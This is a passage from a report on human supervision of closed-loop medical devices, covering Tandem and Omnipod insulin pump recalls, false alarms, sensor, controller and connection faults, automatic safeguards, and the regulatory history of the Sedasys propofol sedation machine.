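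Clinicians therefore advise users to set fewer alarms. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* recommends keeping them to a minimum, especially overnight, and prioritising those for low glucose. Other alarms can vibrate or stay silent. This should help people sleep and take the remaining alarms more seriously. But they may not notice a vibrating or silent alarm until morning, which is acceptable only if the pump can safely go that long without a response.

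### The Tandem Mobi recall

The Mobi is a small, phone-operated insulin pump that Tandem Diabetes Care sells with its Control-IQ software. In November 2026 the FDA gave a fault in the pump its most serious recall classification, Class I. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA listings, dates the recall to 11 November. Ticong's *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) dates the FDA's public safety notice to 25 November.

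According to that notice, as reported in Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), some Mobi pumps could report an occlusion (a blockage in the flow of insulin) when there was none. The pump then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. If this happened repeatedly and the user did not respond promptly, blood glucose could rise far enough to need hospital care. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

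Tandem wrote to customers recommending the removal of the affected pumps. It sent a separate letter with updated instructions for all other Mobi pumps.

Stopping delivery makes sense when a blockage is real, because insulin is not reaching the body anyway and pushing more into a blocked tube can release a surge when the tube clears. But when the alarm is false, stopping cuts off insulin that was arriving normally and so causes the interruption that the alarm is meant to prevent.

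The harm depends on how soon someone answers the alarm. A user who restarts the pump within a few minutes misses very little insulin, but one who sleeps through an alarm at midnight may have had none for seven hours by morning, long enough for the last dose to have largely worn off. Repeated false alarms also teach people to clear the message and restart the pump, which is the wrong response when the tube is blocked. Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Beat Alarm Burnout* warns users that too many alerts can lead them to ignore or silence notifications, with life-threatening results if insulin has stopped.

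The 1,248 injuries are hard to turn into a rate. An earlier Mobi recall, in 2025, covered more than 17,700 pumps, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Even if five times as many were in use a year later, there would have been roughly one serious injury for every 70 pumps, though some users may have been injured more than once.

The total also does not show how these injuries happened. Some users may have missed the alarm, and a louder one would help only them. Others may have put off answering it, or answered every alarm and still received too little insulin because of repeated interruptions.

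### When a fault in the alert system stops the pump

Tandem had two other Class I recalls in 2025, both for problems that began in parts that alert the user. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the t:slim X2, Tandem's larger pump, describes faulty wiring in the speaker. The fault could trigger an error called Malfunction 16, which stopped insulin delivery, left the pump unusable and cut off the glucose readings on it. According to the FDA listing that Recall Atlas reproduces, the malfunction also "prevents audible alerts", so the pump could stop delivering insulin without sounding an alarm.

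The FDA reported 59 injuries and no deaths. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events, including confirmed high blood glucose and events that needed medical care.

On 22 July 2025, Tandem told users that they could keep using a pump that had not failed, but that they needed a backup way to take insulin and should turn on notifications in the phone app. Tandem also planned a software update to detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. A phone is a sensible backup for the pump's alarm because it has its own speaker and battery, but a second device's speaker can also fail. ACP also reports a Class I recall of Dexcom glucose receivers whose speakers might not sound when glucose was dangerously high or low.

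The 2025 fault in Tandem's Mobi insulin pump was a false alarm about the alert system. The pump vibrates using a small motor, and its software checks the electric current through that motor. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice, the software could wrongly detect a motor failure. It then triggered Malfunction 12, which stopped insulin delivery and cut the pump's connection to both the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem wrote to users on 6 October 2025 and offered corrected software. It had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November.

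| Recall | What went wrong | What the pump did | Injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| t:slim X2, 2025 | Wiring fault in the speaker | Stopped for good, possibly without a sound | 59 |
| Mobi, 2025 | False detection of a failed vibration motor | Stopped and lost contact with sensor and phone | 4 |
| Mobi, 2026 | False detection of a blockage | Suspended insulin until the user responded | 1,248 |

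The false blockage caused most of the injuries, even though it was the easiest of these faults for a user to fix. It probably occurred far more often than the others. The pump also seemed to work again after each alarm, whereas Malfunctions 12 and 16 forced people to switch to their backup insulin.

Both 2025 pumps stopped giving insulin because of a real or apparent fault in a part that does not deliver it. The designers presumably thought it unsafe to leave a pump running if it cannot warn its user. But stopping the pump cuts off treatment immediately to avoid the risk that the user will miss a later warning.

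### Should an uncertain machine stop or continue?

The false-alarm calculation gives a way to think about this choice. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real. Let *C* be the extra harm from continuing through a real fault, and *S* the harm from stopping when nothing is wrong. If nobody answers, stopping is the better choice when

*qC* > (1 − *q*)*S*.

If 1 alarm in 22 is real, (1 − *q*)/*q* is 21. Stopping at every alarm then does less harm on average than continuing only if continuing through a real fault is more than 21 times as harmful as stopping for a false alarm.

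A suspected overdose might meet that condition, because nobody can take insulin back out of the body and severe low glucose can kill within hours. A suspected blockage probably does not, since little or no insulin gets through a blocked tube whether the pump runs or not. The main reason to stop a blocked pump is the surge of insulin when the tube clears, and a pump could limit that risk by delivering only a little at a time while it tests the line again. It should still sound the alarm, but a device can warn its user without stopping treatment. The false blockage detections did so much harm because the Mobi stopped delivering insulin as well as sounding the alarm.

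The harm from stopping, *S*, also grows with the time until someone responds to the alarm. In an operating theatre, the anaesthetist is beside the patient and can restart a pump in seconds, so a pump that stops and sounds an alarm may be a good design. The same design is much more dangerous for someone asleep at home. The FDA's review of the Mobi says that users must see or hear well enough to recognise its alarms, but even a person with perfect hearing may sleep through them.

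Users have options between stopping the pump completely and carrying on as before. In another Tandem recall, according to the FDA record, users were told to turn off the automatic control and keep wearing the pump, which then returns to its preset rates.

Other faults do stop all insulin delivery. The Mobi pump does this after a reset, and also sets its record of insulin still active in the body to zero, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Pump & IOB Reset Alarm on the Tandem Mobi System*. Stopping automatic doses is easy to defend, because a controller that relied on the zero could give far too much insulin. It is less clear why the preset background rate should also stop, since it does not depend on that record.

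The hospital monitors that Drew and colleagues studied have a similar problem. When electrical noise persists, they stop checking for dangerous heart rhythms and sound an alarm. This spares staff a run of false rhythm alarms, but the monitor would not detect a cardiac arrest from the heart trace until someone fixed the signal.

### Fewer alarms, or earlier ones?

The simplest remedy is to wait a few seconds before sounding the alarm. In the gynaecological unit, 871 of the 1,873 alarms about patients' condition were momentary and probably ended without anyone intervening, so a short delay might have prevented nearly half of them. Drew and colleagues also recommend adjustable delays for some alarms. However, a delay also makes every real alarm later. Fifteen seconds matters more when a sedated patient has stopped breathing than in insulin delivery, where it hardly matters.

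Software can instead try to filter out false alarms, but it may also suppress some real ones. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the false alarms in the earlier example and 5% of the real ones. Nearly 1 alarm in 3 would then be real, compared with 1 in 22 before, but the share of dangerous faults that trigger no alarm would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people respond. If the supervisor used to answer 80% of real alarms, they would now have to answer at least 84% to catch as many faults as before. That seems a modest improvement after such a large drop in false alarms, but it may not happen. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue or improves responses. A validated questionnaire for alarm fatigue now exists, but they report that no one had yet used it to test a remedy.

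They also point out that many alarm projects classify alarms only as technically true or false. A filter that did this perfectly would have kept all 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco, although 93% of them needed no treatment.

Monitors can avoid some of this trade-off by using more information. Drew and colleagues found that some false alarms occurred because the heart's signal was weak in some electrical leads, while other leads on the same patient showed it clearly. Software that checked all the available leads could prevent those alarms without a longer delay or a more extreme alarm threshold.

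Another approach is to rank alarms so that the most urgent ones stand out. Tandem's pumps show a yellow light for alerts and a red one for alarms about a possible interruption to insulin. The San Francisco monitors had four levels, from a silent message to continuous beeping, and the staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day. Ranking also fails when the false alarms are in the top category, since a false blockage alarm on the Mobi would have looked as urgent as a real one.

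The opposite remedy is to sound the alarm sooner, for example with software that predicts low blood pressure. *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia* describes a randomised trial in which Maheshwari and colleagues tested such software in 214 surgical patients. Patients whose clinicians received its alerts had no less low blood pressure than the others. The investigators suggested alerting at a lower predicted risk, to give more warning, and simplifying the treatment instructions. Alerting earlier would probably also produce more false alarms.

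## What do incident reports show, and which safeguards work without the supervisor?

Incident reports describe several serious faults that people supervising an insulin loop had little chance of noticing before their glucose changed. Some set off no alarm, and others left the display looking normal. Automatic safeguards can limit the harm without anyone's attention, but each one covers only some faults. A safeguard can also cause harm, as the false blockage alarms on the Mobi did.

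Felippe and colleagues sort the failures of blood-pressure loops into three groups, which also apply to loops that deliver other drugs. In a sensor fault, the measurement is wrong or missing. In a controller fault, the measurement is right but the software calculates the wrong dose. In a connection fault, a reading or a dose is lost between parts of the loop, and a leak between pump and patient fits best in this group. Felippe and colleagues point out that all three can have the same effect on the patient, so a supervisor who sees blood pressure falling may not know what to fix.

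### Sensor faults

According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice, some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave falsely low readings. People who trust such a reading may eat when they don't need to, or skip insulin they do need. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, the most reported deaths of any recall covered here.

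People can use these sensors alone or with a connected insulin pump, and the FDA does not say how many of those harmed were using a loop. In a loop, the controller would respond to the false reading by cutting insulin. If a sensor shows only a fraction *s* of the true glucose, a controller that holds the displayed value at a target *T* is really holding the patient at

*T*/*s*.

If the target is 110 mg/dL and the sensor reads 30% low, true glucose would settle at about 157. If the sensor reads 50% low, true glucose would settle at 220. The display would show 110 in both cases. A finger-prick test would expose the error, and Abbott advises one when readings don't match symptoms. But moderately high glucose often causes no obvious symptoms, so the user may have no reason to test.

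Anaesthetists can be misled in a similar way. *Electrocardiographic Interference on Bispectral Index Monitor* (Doyal, Doyal and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman having weight-loss surgery whose BIS monitor sometimes picked up her heartbeat as brain activity. The sensor was in the right place and the monitor showed adequate signal quality. She was receiving a high concentration of anaesthetic gas, so the clinicians expected a low BIS and suspected that the displayed number was too high. They could see the heartbeat in the waveform, but the number alone looked normal for surgery.

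Doyal and colleagues suspect that deep anaesthesia had weakened the patient's brain waves enough for the heart's signal to show through. She was not on a closed-loop system, but in such a system this fault could reinforce itself. A falsely high BIS would lead the controller to give more drug, which would weaken the brain waves further and make the heart's signal a larger part of the reading.

Muscle activity can also raise the BIS when the patient is no closer to waking. *Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries* (Casteleiro-Roca, Calvo-Rolle and colleagues, 2017) notes that the monitor detects only some of these false signals. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) suggests that sensor limitations may be a fundamental barrier to accurate control, and gives the relation between muscle relaxants and the BIS as an example. The muscle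 relaxant that AsisTIVA gives could therefore affect the BIS reading it uses to dose propofol.

### Controller faults

Software errors are hard to spot because the sensor reading is correct and the pump delivers exactly the dose the software sets. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes one in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software, used with an updated controller called Control-IQ+. When the pump loses contact with the glucose sensor, the software has to estimate how glucose changed during the gap. For example, if glucose was 280 mg/dL before a 20-minute gap and 200 mg/dL after it, it fell by an average of 4 mg/dL a minute, and the controller should probably be reducing insulin already. Version 7.9 could get this trend wrong if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, and then deliver too much or too little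 insulin.

A user could have seen the gap and the high readings, but would have found it much harder to tell that the software had misjudged the trend, because extra insulin after a high reading looks reasonable. Tandem began phoning affected customers on 28 February 2025 and told them to turn off Control-IQ+.

In August 2025 Tandem started another recall, for pumps that could give an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. The possible result is low glucose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the FDA record. The affected software versions include 7.9.0.1, whose number suggests it came after the recalled 7.9 and may have been an update to it.

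The pump records its doses, so a user could in principle see an unexpected correction. But Control-IQ routinely gives automatic corrections, and one more would not look like a fault. Many users would find out only when their glucose fell, because to recognise the problem sooner they would have to work out whether their glucose and active insulin justified the dose, and they rely on the controller for that calculation.

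The FDA put this recall in Class II, for faults that usually cause temporary harm or are unlikely to cause serious harm. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* lists 122,958 units, while the FDA's record for the more serious trend defect lists 85 Mobi pumps. A recall's class is therefore a poor guide to how many people a fault could affect.

### Connection faults

A phone app can stop an insulin pump even if the pump does not need the app to deliver insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* notice describes an app that could repeatedly crash and be restarted by the phone. This cycle caused excessive Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA lists 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024.

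This fault was easier to notice than the software errors, because the pump shows its battery level and gives a low-battery alert. Tandem asked users to make sure the pump was fully or almost fully charged before they went to sleep. It released a corrected app in March, but warned in August that batteries might still be draining, and then released another version.

The defect behind the 2026 recall of Omnipod 5 pods was harder for the supervisor to detect. A pod is a small pump that the user sticks to the skin and replaces every three days. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice, some pods had a small tear in the internal tubing, so insulin leaked inside the pod instead of reaching the body. The manufacturer, Insulet, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. It wrote to customers in March, and again in April to make clear that they might not be able to detect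 the defect.

Two alarms could sound, but neither detected the leak itself. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) explains that enough leaked insulin could short-circuit the pod, which would then stop and sound a hazard alarm. If the pod kept running and glucose stayed high, the controller might reach its limit for automatic insulin delivery and alert the user to check their glucose.

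The loop itself can hide a small leak. If a share *l* of the insulin leaks away and the body needs a dose *D*, the controller has to order

*D*/(1 − *l*).

A 20% leak requires 25% more insulin than usual, and the controller may deliver this without the user noticing. A 50% leak requires twice the usual amount, which is more likely to hit the controller's limit. By the time the alert sounds, glucose has probably been high for a while. A person who set the doses by hand would see glucose start to rise sooner, because nothing would be compensating for the leak.

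A second FDA *Insulin Pump Recall* notice concerns pods with a tear in the tubing just above the skin. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries by 20 May. The user might detect the leak by feeling wetness or smelling insulin, without relying on the sensor, the controller or an alarm. But the FDA warns that it can go unnoticed and trigger no alert.

Wireless connections fail often enough to show up in small trials. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, which pools trials without remote supervision by researchers, reports that two adults had severe low glucose at night, each an hour after the link to the pump failed. Both recovered fully. The controller had suspended insulin before the link failed, so the lost link was probably not the only cause. The investigators point to exercise in one case and, in the other, to extra insulin delivered while the user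 was changing an infusion set. Both adults had a history of not feeling low glucose coming on, so they lacked the warning many people would depend on if the machine failed.

Felippe and colleagues trace some failed or delayed dose changes in blood-pressure loops to driver software and mismatched communication protocols. A pump that misses a command may keep running at the old rate, so it looks normal to an anaesthetist who glances at it. The swapped syringe pumps in the AsisTIVA trial were also a connection fault, though staff caused it.

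### How much the report counts can tell us

Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, analysed reports about automated insulin delivery in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database. Manufacturers must report to it, and patients and clinicians can do so voluntarily. They searched by device name for 2016 to 2023 and found 101 reports after removing duplicates. Of these, 97 concerned Medtronic systems, three the Omnipod 5 and one Tandem's t:slim X2.

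The most common themes were broken pumps (26 reports), inaccurate glucose measurement (15) and faulty battery caps (12). Seven reports described overdosing, seven underdosing and five communication problems. These counts may overstate hardware problems relative to software problems, because people are more likely to recognise and report a cracked case than a software error. If a software error makes someone's glucose fall overnight, they may attribute the fall to what they ate for dinner.

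Ferguson and Lin's event rates are much less certain than the counts. They assume that only 1 event in 100 reaches the database, and divide by their own estimates of sales. For Medtronic, this gives

97 × 100 / 350,000 ≈ 2.8%,

or about 2,770 events per 100,000 devices. If 1 event in 10 reached the database, the rate would be a tenth of that. Ferguson and Lin argue that using the same assumption for every manufacturer keeps the comparison fair, but this holds only if events involving each company's devices are equally likely to reach the database and turn up in the search.

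That seems unlikely. The Associated Press found more than 150,000 reports of deaths or injuries related to Medtronic insulin pumps, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Many must have involved pumps without automatic control, but the contrast with 97 still suggests that searching by device name misses many reports. Almost none of those 150,000 reports included a code for what had gone wrong with the device, so researchers would have to work that out from the written descriptions.

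Report totals also depend heavily on who files them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI, and found that the vast majority concerned two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose app. According to the consultancy MedDeviceGuide, glucose monitors and insulin pumps accounted for more than half of the 14.4 million reports on all devices from 2020 to 2025, mainly because a few manufacturers report in high volume. Some of those reports describe no harm. *BetaBionics’ iLet and the MAUDE Red Flag*, a post on the specialist blog Diabettech, cites a "malfunction" report which states that the user's glucose was unaffected.

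A sharp rise in reports is therefore hard to interpret. beudamed's *PSUR Report*, an online tool that tabulates FDA data, shows 1,168 reports for automated insulin controllers in the two years to June 2026, up from 42 in the two years before. The number of reports is

users × events per user × share of events reported.

If the number of users quadrupled and the share of events reported rose sevenfold, reports would rise 28-fold with no change in safety. The same tool lists no controller recalls in those two years, even though the Control-IQ+ trend defect led to a Class I recall in February 2025. The FDA files that recall under pumps, so a search for controller faults would miss one of the clearest examples.

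Even the number of devices in a recall can be a poor denominator for an injury rate. The table compares the battery-draining phone app with the Omnipod 5 leak. It assumes that everyone ran the app for all 63 days between its release and the injury count, and that each pod was worn for three days. The FDA gives the number of Omnipod "units", but the model description suggests that each unit is a pack of five, so the table shows both possibilities.

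| Recall | Units | Injuries | Injuries per 1,000 units | Injuries per 100 years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 85,863 | 224 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Omnipod 5, if a unit is one pod | 1,240,115 | 476 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Omnipod 5, if a unit is a pack of five | 1,240,115 | 476 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The app looks about seven times as harmful as the pods per unit, but per year of use the pods look either about three times as harmful as the app or somewhat less harmful than it, depending on what counts as a unit. None of these rates is accurate, because many people will have used the app for less than 63 days and many pods were probably never worn.

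The missing information about supervisors is a bigger problem for judging human oversight. Suppose every injury from the phone app happened because the user didn't notice the battery running down in time. The 224 injuries could then have come from 250 low batteries, of which users caught about 10%, or from 22,400, of which they caught 99%. People have little reason to report a battery they recharged in time, so we can't tell from the database whether users missed most of the low batteries or caught nearly all of them.

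Clinical studies report how many people used a system, but they record too few events to reveal much about rare faults. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* recorded six device faults among 26 people using a loop: four in pumps, one in a sensor and one in a phone. None led to harm. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, one of the 46 people in the loop group developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed. The investigators classed this as unrelated to closed-loop therapy. That is reasonable as a judgement of the algorithm, but a user supervising the loop at home still has to notice when an infusion set fails.

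*Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed people for their first year on Omnipod 5, and its results are more reassuring than the recalls. Hospital visits for high glucose or ketoacidosis fell from 15 in the year before to six, or from 0.15 to 0.06 per person, and none of the six was due to pump failure. There was no control group, and some people may have started on the loop after an unusually bad year. The problems listed in the study also differ from those in the FDA database, and include seven user errors and six faulty handsets but only one sensor fault.

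### Safeguards that need no one's attention

Dose limits are the simplest automatic protection, because they restrict harm even when nobody knows what has failed. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) describes a system that keeps propofol within its therapeutic window, the range between too little to work and too much to be safe. Most patients should never reach the limits, so reaching one is a sign to the anaesthetist that this patient is unusual. The dose then stays within bounds, which gives the anaesthetist time to decide what to do.

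Clinicians cannot measure the concentration of propofol in the blood during routine surgery, so these limits apply to the concentration the system predicts for an average patient. A very sensitive patient could receive too much without reaching the limit. Researchers have therefore proposed adding limits based on other effects of the drug, such as the fall in blood pressure. *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, by van Heusden, West and colleagues, proposes simulated scenarios for testing controllers that work within such constraints.

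A limit on the infusion rate slows an overdose but does not prevent it. Suppose someone needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, the pump can give at most 3, and the sensor is stuck on a high reading. After two hours they have received 4 units too many. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the excess is enough to lower it by 200 mg/dL over the next few hours. The controller also needs a limit on the total dose over several hours, or a rule that counts insulin still active in the body.

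Signal-quality checks are meant to keep bad readings from reaching the controller. Felippe and colleagues recommend rejecting values that are impossible or that change implausibly fast, and telling the clinician when two cuff readings in a row are missing. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, describe a sedation loop that holds propofol at the last dose and alerts the nurse when BIS signal quality drops below 50%, then later resumes automatic control.

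This would not have caught the heartbeat in Doyal and colleagues' case, where the signal quality was adequate. Casteleiro-Roca and colleagues built a different kind of check, which predicts the BIS from the propofol rate and the patient's muscle activity. The software flags a fault when

|measured BIS − predicted BIS| > allowed error.

The clinicians in Doyal's case reasoned similarly when they noticed that the BIS was too high for so much anaesthetic. Casteleiro-Roca and colleagues developed the software with data from 50 fairly healthy patients, covering only the middle phase of anaesthesia. They acknowledge that it can't tell a faulty sensor from a patient who responds unusually. This seriously limits it as an automatic safeguard, because the controller should ignore a false reading but respond to a real one, even if it is surprising. The software can warn the clinician, who still has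 to work out whether the sensor or the patient is the cause.

Averaging is a cruder way to deal with noise. The propofol controller that Liu and colleagues tested averages the BIS over three minutes so that brief disturbances don't keep changing the dose. The averaging also slows the controller's response, since a three-minute average lags a steady change by about a minute and a half.

Designers can also limit how fast the controller corrects the patient. This protects against sudden errors, and it matters in some conditions even when everything works. For instance, a rapid fall in blood pressure can harm someone who has had a bleed in the brain. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, handled this in computer simulations by giving the controller a moving target, which approaches the final one along the curve

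*e*^(−2*t*).

If pressure starts at 140 mmHg and the final target is 100, the temporary target is about 115 when *t* is 0.5 and 105 when *t* is 1, so most of the correction comes early. In simulation, the system was within 5 mmHg of its target after about five minutes in 95% of runs. In pigs undergoing surgery, the controller was on target 94% of the time when it lowered pressure but only 57% of the time when it raised it. Safeguards tested only in simulation therefore need further testing before anyone relies on them.

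Communication checks guard against lost commands. The controller and pump exchange a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the pump confirms each new dose. If the wireless link fails and the messages stop, both devices can switch to a safer behaviour without waiting for someone to notice. These checks would not have detected the Omnipod leak, because the pod received its commands and ran its pump, and the insulin was lost afterwards. They also might not have prevented the drained batteries, which were caused by too much communication. A limit on how often the app could contact the pump might have worked better.

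Each of these checks needs a fallback mode, and the best one depends on what was happening before the fault. Holding the last dose is sensible for a brief loss of signal in a stable patient, but dangerous if a false reading had already raised the dose. A preset insulin rate is usually safer for a long interruption, but it can be wrong if the controller had just suspended insulin to prevent low blood glucose. This had happened in the two overnight cases, where returning to the preset rate would have resumed insulin at a bad time. A better fallback might keep insulin suspended for a limited period before returning to the preset rate.

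*Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* warns that a PID controller may behave erratically when interference interrupts its readings, and says that a controller with a model of the drug's effects is probably safer. The model can estimate the patient's response until the signal returns, though its errors will grow if the patient's condition changes in the meantime.

### When a more elaborate controller does worse

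A more sophisticated controller does not replace these safeguards, and it can make control worse if the signal is poor. The best example is an obstetric blood-pressure system in Felippe and colleagues' review, whose median error rose from 9.5% to 13.1% when its designers added a trend rule. The simpler version, DIVA, acted when the mother's systolic pressure fell below 90% of her baseline. It gave phenylephrine if her heart rate was at least 60 beats a minute and ephedrine, which speeds up the heart, if it was lower. ADIVA, the version with the trend rule, also injected faster when pressure was falling and more slowly when it was rising.

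ADIVA should have corrected falls in pressure sooner. Instead, the error grew and pressure also swung more around its typical level (9.8% compared with 7.3% for DIVA). Both differences were statistically significant. Noise in the finger-cuff signal is a plausible cause, because a trend is much more sensitive to noise than a single reading. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, a trend calculated from two readings taken a time Δ*t* apart has an error of

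√2 × σ/Δ*t*.

With σ at 3 mmHg and readings 10 seconds apart, the error in the trend is about 25 mmHg a minute. A real fall of 10 mmHg a minute would be indistinguishable from noise, and the controller would often speed up or slow down unnecessarily. With readings a minute apart, the error drops to about 4 mmHg a minute, but the controller has to wait longer to detect the fall.

Simpler controllers that used an ordinary arm cuff did better still, with median errors of 4% to 6%. That comparison is weaker because it is between separate trials and because an arm cuff misses swings between readings. Simple controllers are not always best. PID controllers with a catheter in an artery had median errors of 3% to 5% in major surgery and intensive care, where pressure is harder to control. The four-drug system for heart surgery kept pressure within 20% of its target 79.4% of the time, compared with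 65.5% by hand, though it needed extensive setup.

Felippe and colleagues conclude that designers should match the controller's complexity to the quality of the signal, and that the controller should switch to more conservative rules when the signal deteriorates. For example, ADIVA could have used its trend rule only while the finger cuff gave a clean reading. This would depend on the software detecting a bad signal, and the BIS monitor did not detect one when it picked up a heartbeat.

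## Can automation let less specialised staff supervise, and do skills last?

If automatic safeguards can stop a drug without anyone's attention, the supervisor might not need to be a specialist. The best test of this idea is Sedasys, a machine that let endoscopy teams give propofol without an anaesthetist in the room. It performed well in fairly healthy patients, but US regulators still required an anaesthetist on site, and it lasted less than two years on the American market. Supervisors who start out skilled may also lose the ability to take over, but the evidence on this is limited and conflicting.

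### How Sedasys worked

The US label for propofol restricts its use to clinicians trained in general anaesthesia because the drug can dangerously impair breathing. Endoscopy teams working without an anaesthetist usually give midazolam and an opioid instead, and their patients take longer to recover.

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), Sedasys monitored the patient's oxygen level, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and responsiveness. It tested responsiveness every few minutes by using a recorded voice and a vibrating handset to prompt the patient to squeeze the handset. A slow or missing response suggested that sedation was too deep. If deafness or arthritis made the handset unsuitable, the nurse checked responsiveness and entered the result.

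The clinician chose the infusion rate. Sedasys capped the starting rate, enforced a three-minute wait between increases and limited increases in patients who responded poorly. Its reaction to trouble depended on the problem:

- If oxygen saturation fell to 92% or breathing slowed, it paused the propofol and later restarted it at a lower rate.
- If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it stopped the propofol until the clinician restarted it.
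- If blood pressure or heart rate was abnormal, it sounded an alarm but left the dose alone, because too much propofol is only one of several possible causes.

It also increased the oxygen supply from 2 litres a minute to 8 when saturation fell below 96%, and to 12 at 88% or less.

Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, say that Sedasys was not a closed-loop system because it could never raise the dose by itself. This made false alarms fairly safe, since the worst likely result was an uncomfortable patient. But the clinician could still give too much propofol. In the main trial, teams gave extra doses in 77% of colonoscopies, and the only firm limit was a 90-second wait between doses. The machine warned against an extra dose when a patient had stopped breathing, but did not prevent it. Lin and colleagues say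 the system blocked such doses, so the version on sale may have been stricter.

### The trials

Unlike the larger anaesthesia trials, two early studies tested the same machine under different supervisors. An anaesthetist ran Sedasys for 48 patients, and endoscopy teams then ran it for another 48. Patients' oxygen levels fell slightly more with the endoscopy teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The studies were small and not randomised, and an anaesthetist was present throughout, so they are weak evidence of how the teams would have coped alone.

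The main trial took place at eight centres in 2007. The investigators randomised 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

The main outcome combined how far oxygen saturation fell with how long it stayed low. For example, 30 seconds at 85%, five points below the 90% threshold, would count as 150. In colonoscopy, the average was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with usual sedation (p = 0.004). In examinations of the gullet and stomach, it was 38.6 and 60.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adding the two procedures together gives these totals:

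| Patients with at least one episode | Sedasys (496) | Usual sedation (504) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for more than 15 seconds | 35 (7%) | 80 (16%) |
| No breathing for more than 30 seconds | 179 (36%) | 176 (35%) |
| Deeper sedation than intended | 12 (2.4%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Low oxygen recorded as an adverse event | 1 (0.2%) | 28 (5.6%) |

Patients stopped breathing about equally often in the two groups, but fewer than half as many Sedasys patients had low oxygen. The extra oxygen probably explains part of this difference. Control patients also received at least 2 litres a minute, but no machine increased it when their saturation fell. The trial changed the drug, the monitoring and the oxygen supply together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the most important comparison for deciding whether Sedasys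 could replace an anaesthetist.

The adverse-event figures exaggerate the benefit, and the monitor readings are more reliable. Among patients whose monitors showed low oxygen, investigators recorded an adverse event for 1 of the 35 in the Sedasys group and apparently for 28 of the 80 in the control group. Some control episodes were more severe, but the staff also knew which treatment each patient received and may have judged the machine more leniently. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event, and one control patient needed help breathing with a mask.

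### What regulators required of the team

In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions. All ten members wanted a three-person team, including one person with at least a nurse's training whose only duties would be to watch the machine and manage the patient's airway. The FDA later decided that the number of people did not matter as long as whoever managed the sedation had no other duties. Both arrangements avoid the divided attention that makes supervision difficult in endoscopy.

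The FDA nevertheless refused approval in 2010. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and a spokeswoman said the letter did not mean that the FDA had found the system unsafe or ineffective, according to Tsikitas's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. In its summary, the FDA said that some patients had become too deeply sedated and that no clinical study had shown the company's training would prepare staff to deal with this. It also doubted that extra airway training was enough for people who had never learned general anaesthesia.

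The 12 episodes of overly deep sedation with Sedasys, compared with 5 under usual care, are weak evidence that Sedasys was worse, since the difference could easily be due to chance. But the FDA had to decide whether these teams could rescue a patient, and the trial had too few emergencies to show whether they could.

The FDA approved the system in May 2013 for adults in ASA classes 1 and 2 having either of the two procedures. Users needed special training, which included five simulated scenarios, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available. The FDA said it remained to be seen whether such training could replace anaesthetists' hands-on experience.

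The company also had to run two studies that might have allowed the FDA to drop the on-site requirement. One would have measured how well supervisors responded to alarms in 866 patients. The FDA expected a response to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would have kept the requirement in place. If 7% of patients had low oxygen, as in the main trial, about 60 would have tested the team. Even if the team had responded every time, the true miss rate could have been as high as 5%, by the rule of three. The number of patients who tested the team would probably have been higher than 60, because the first alarm sounded at an oxygen saturation of 92%.

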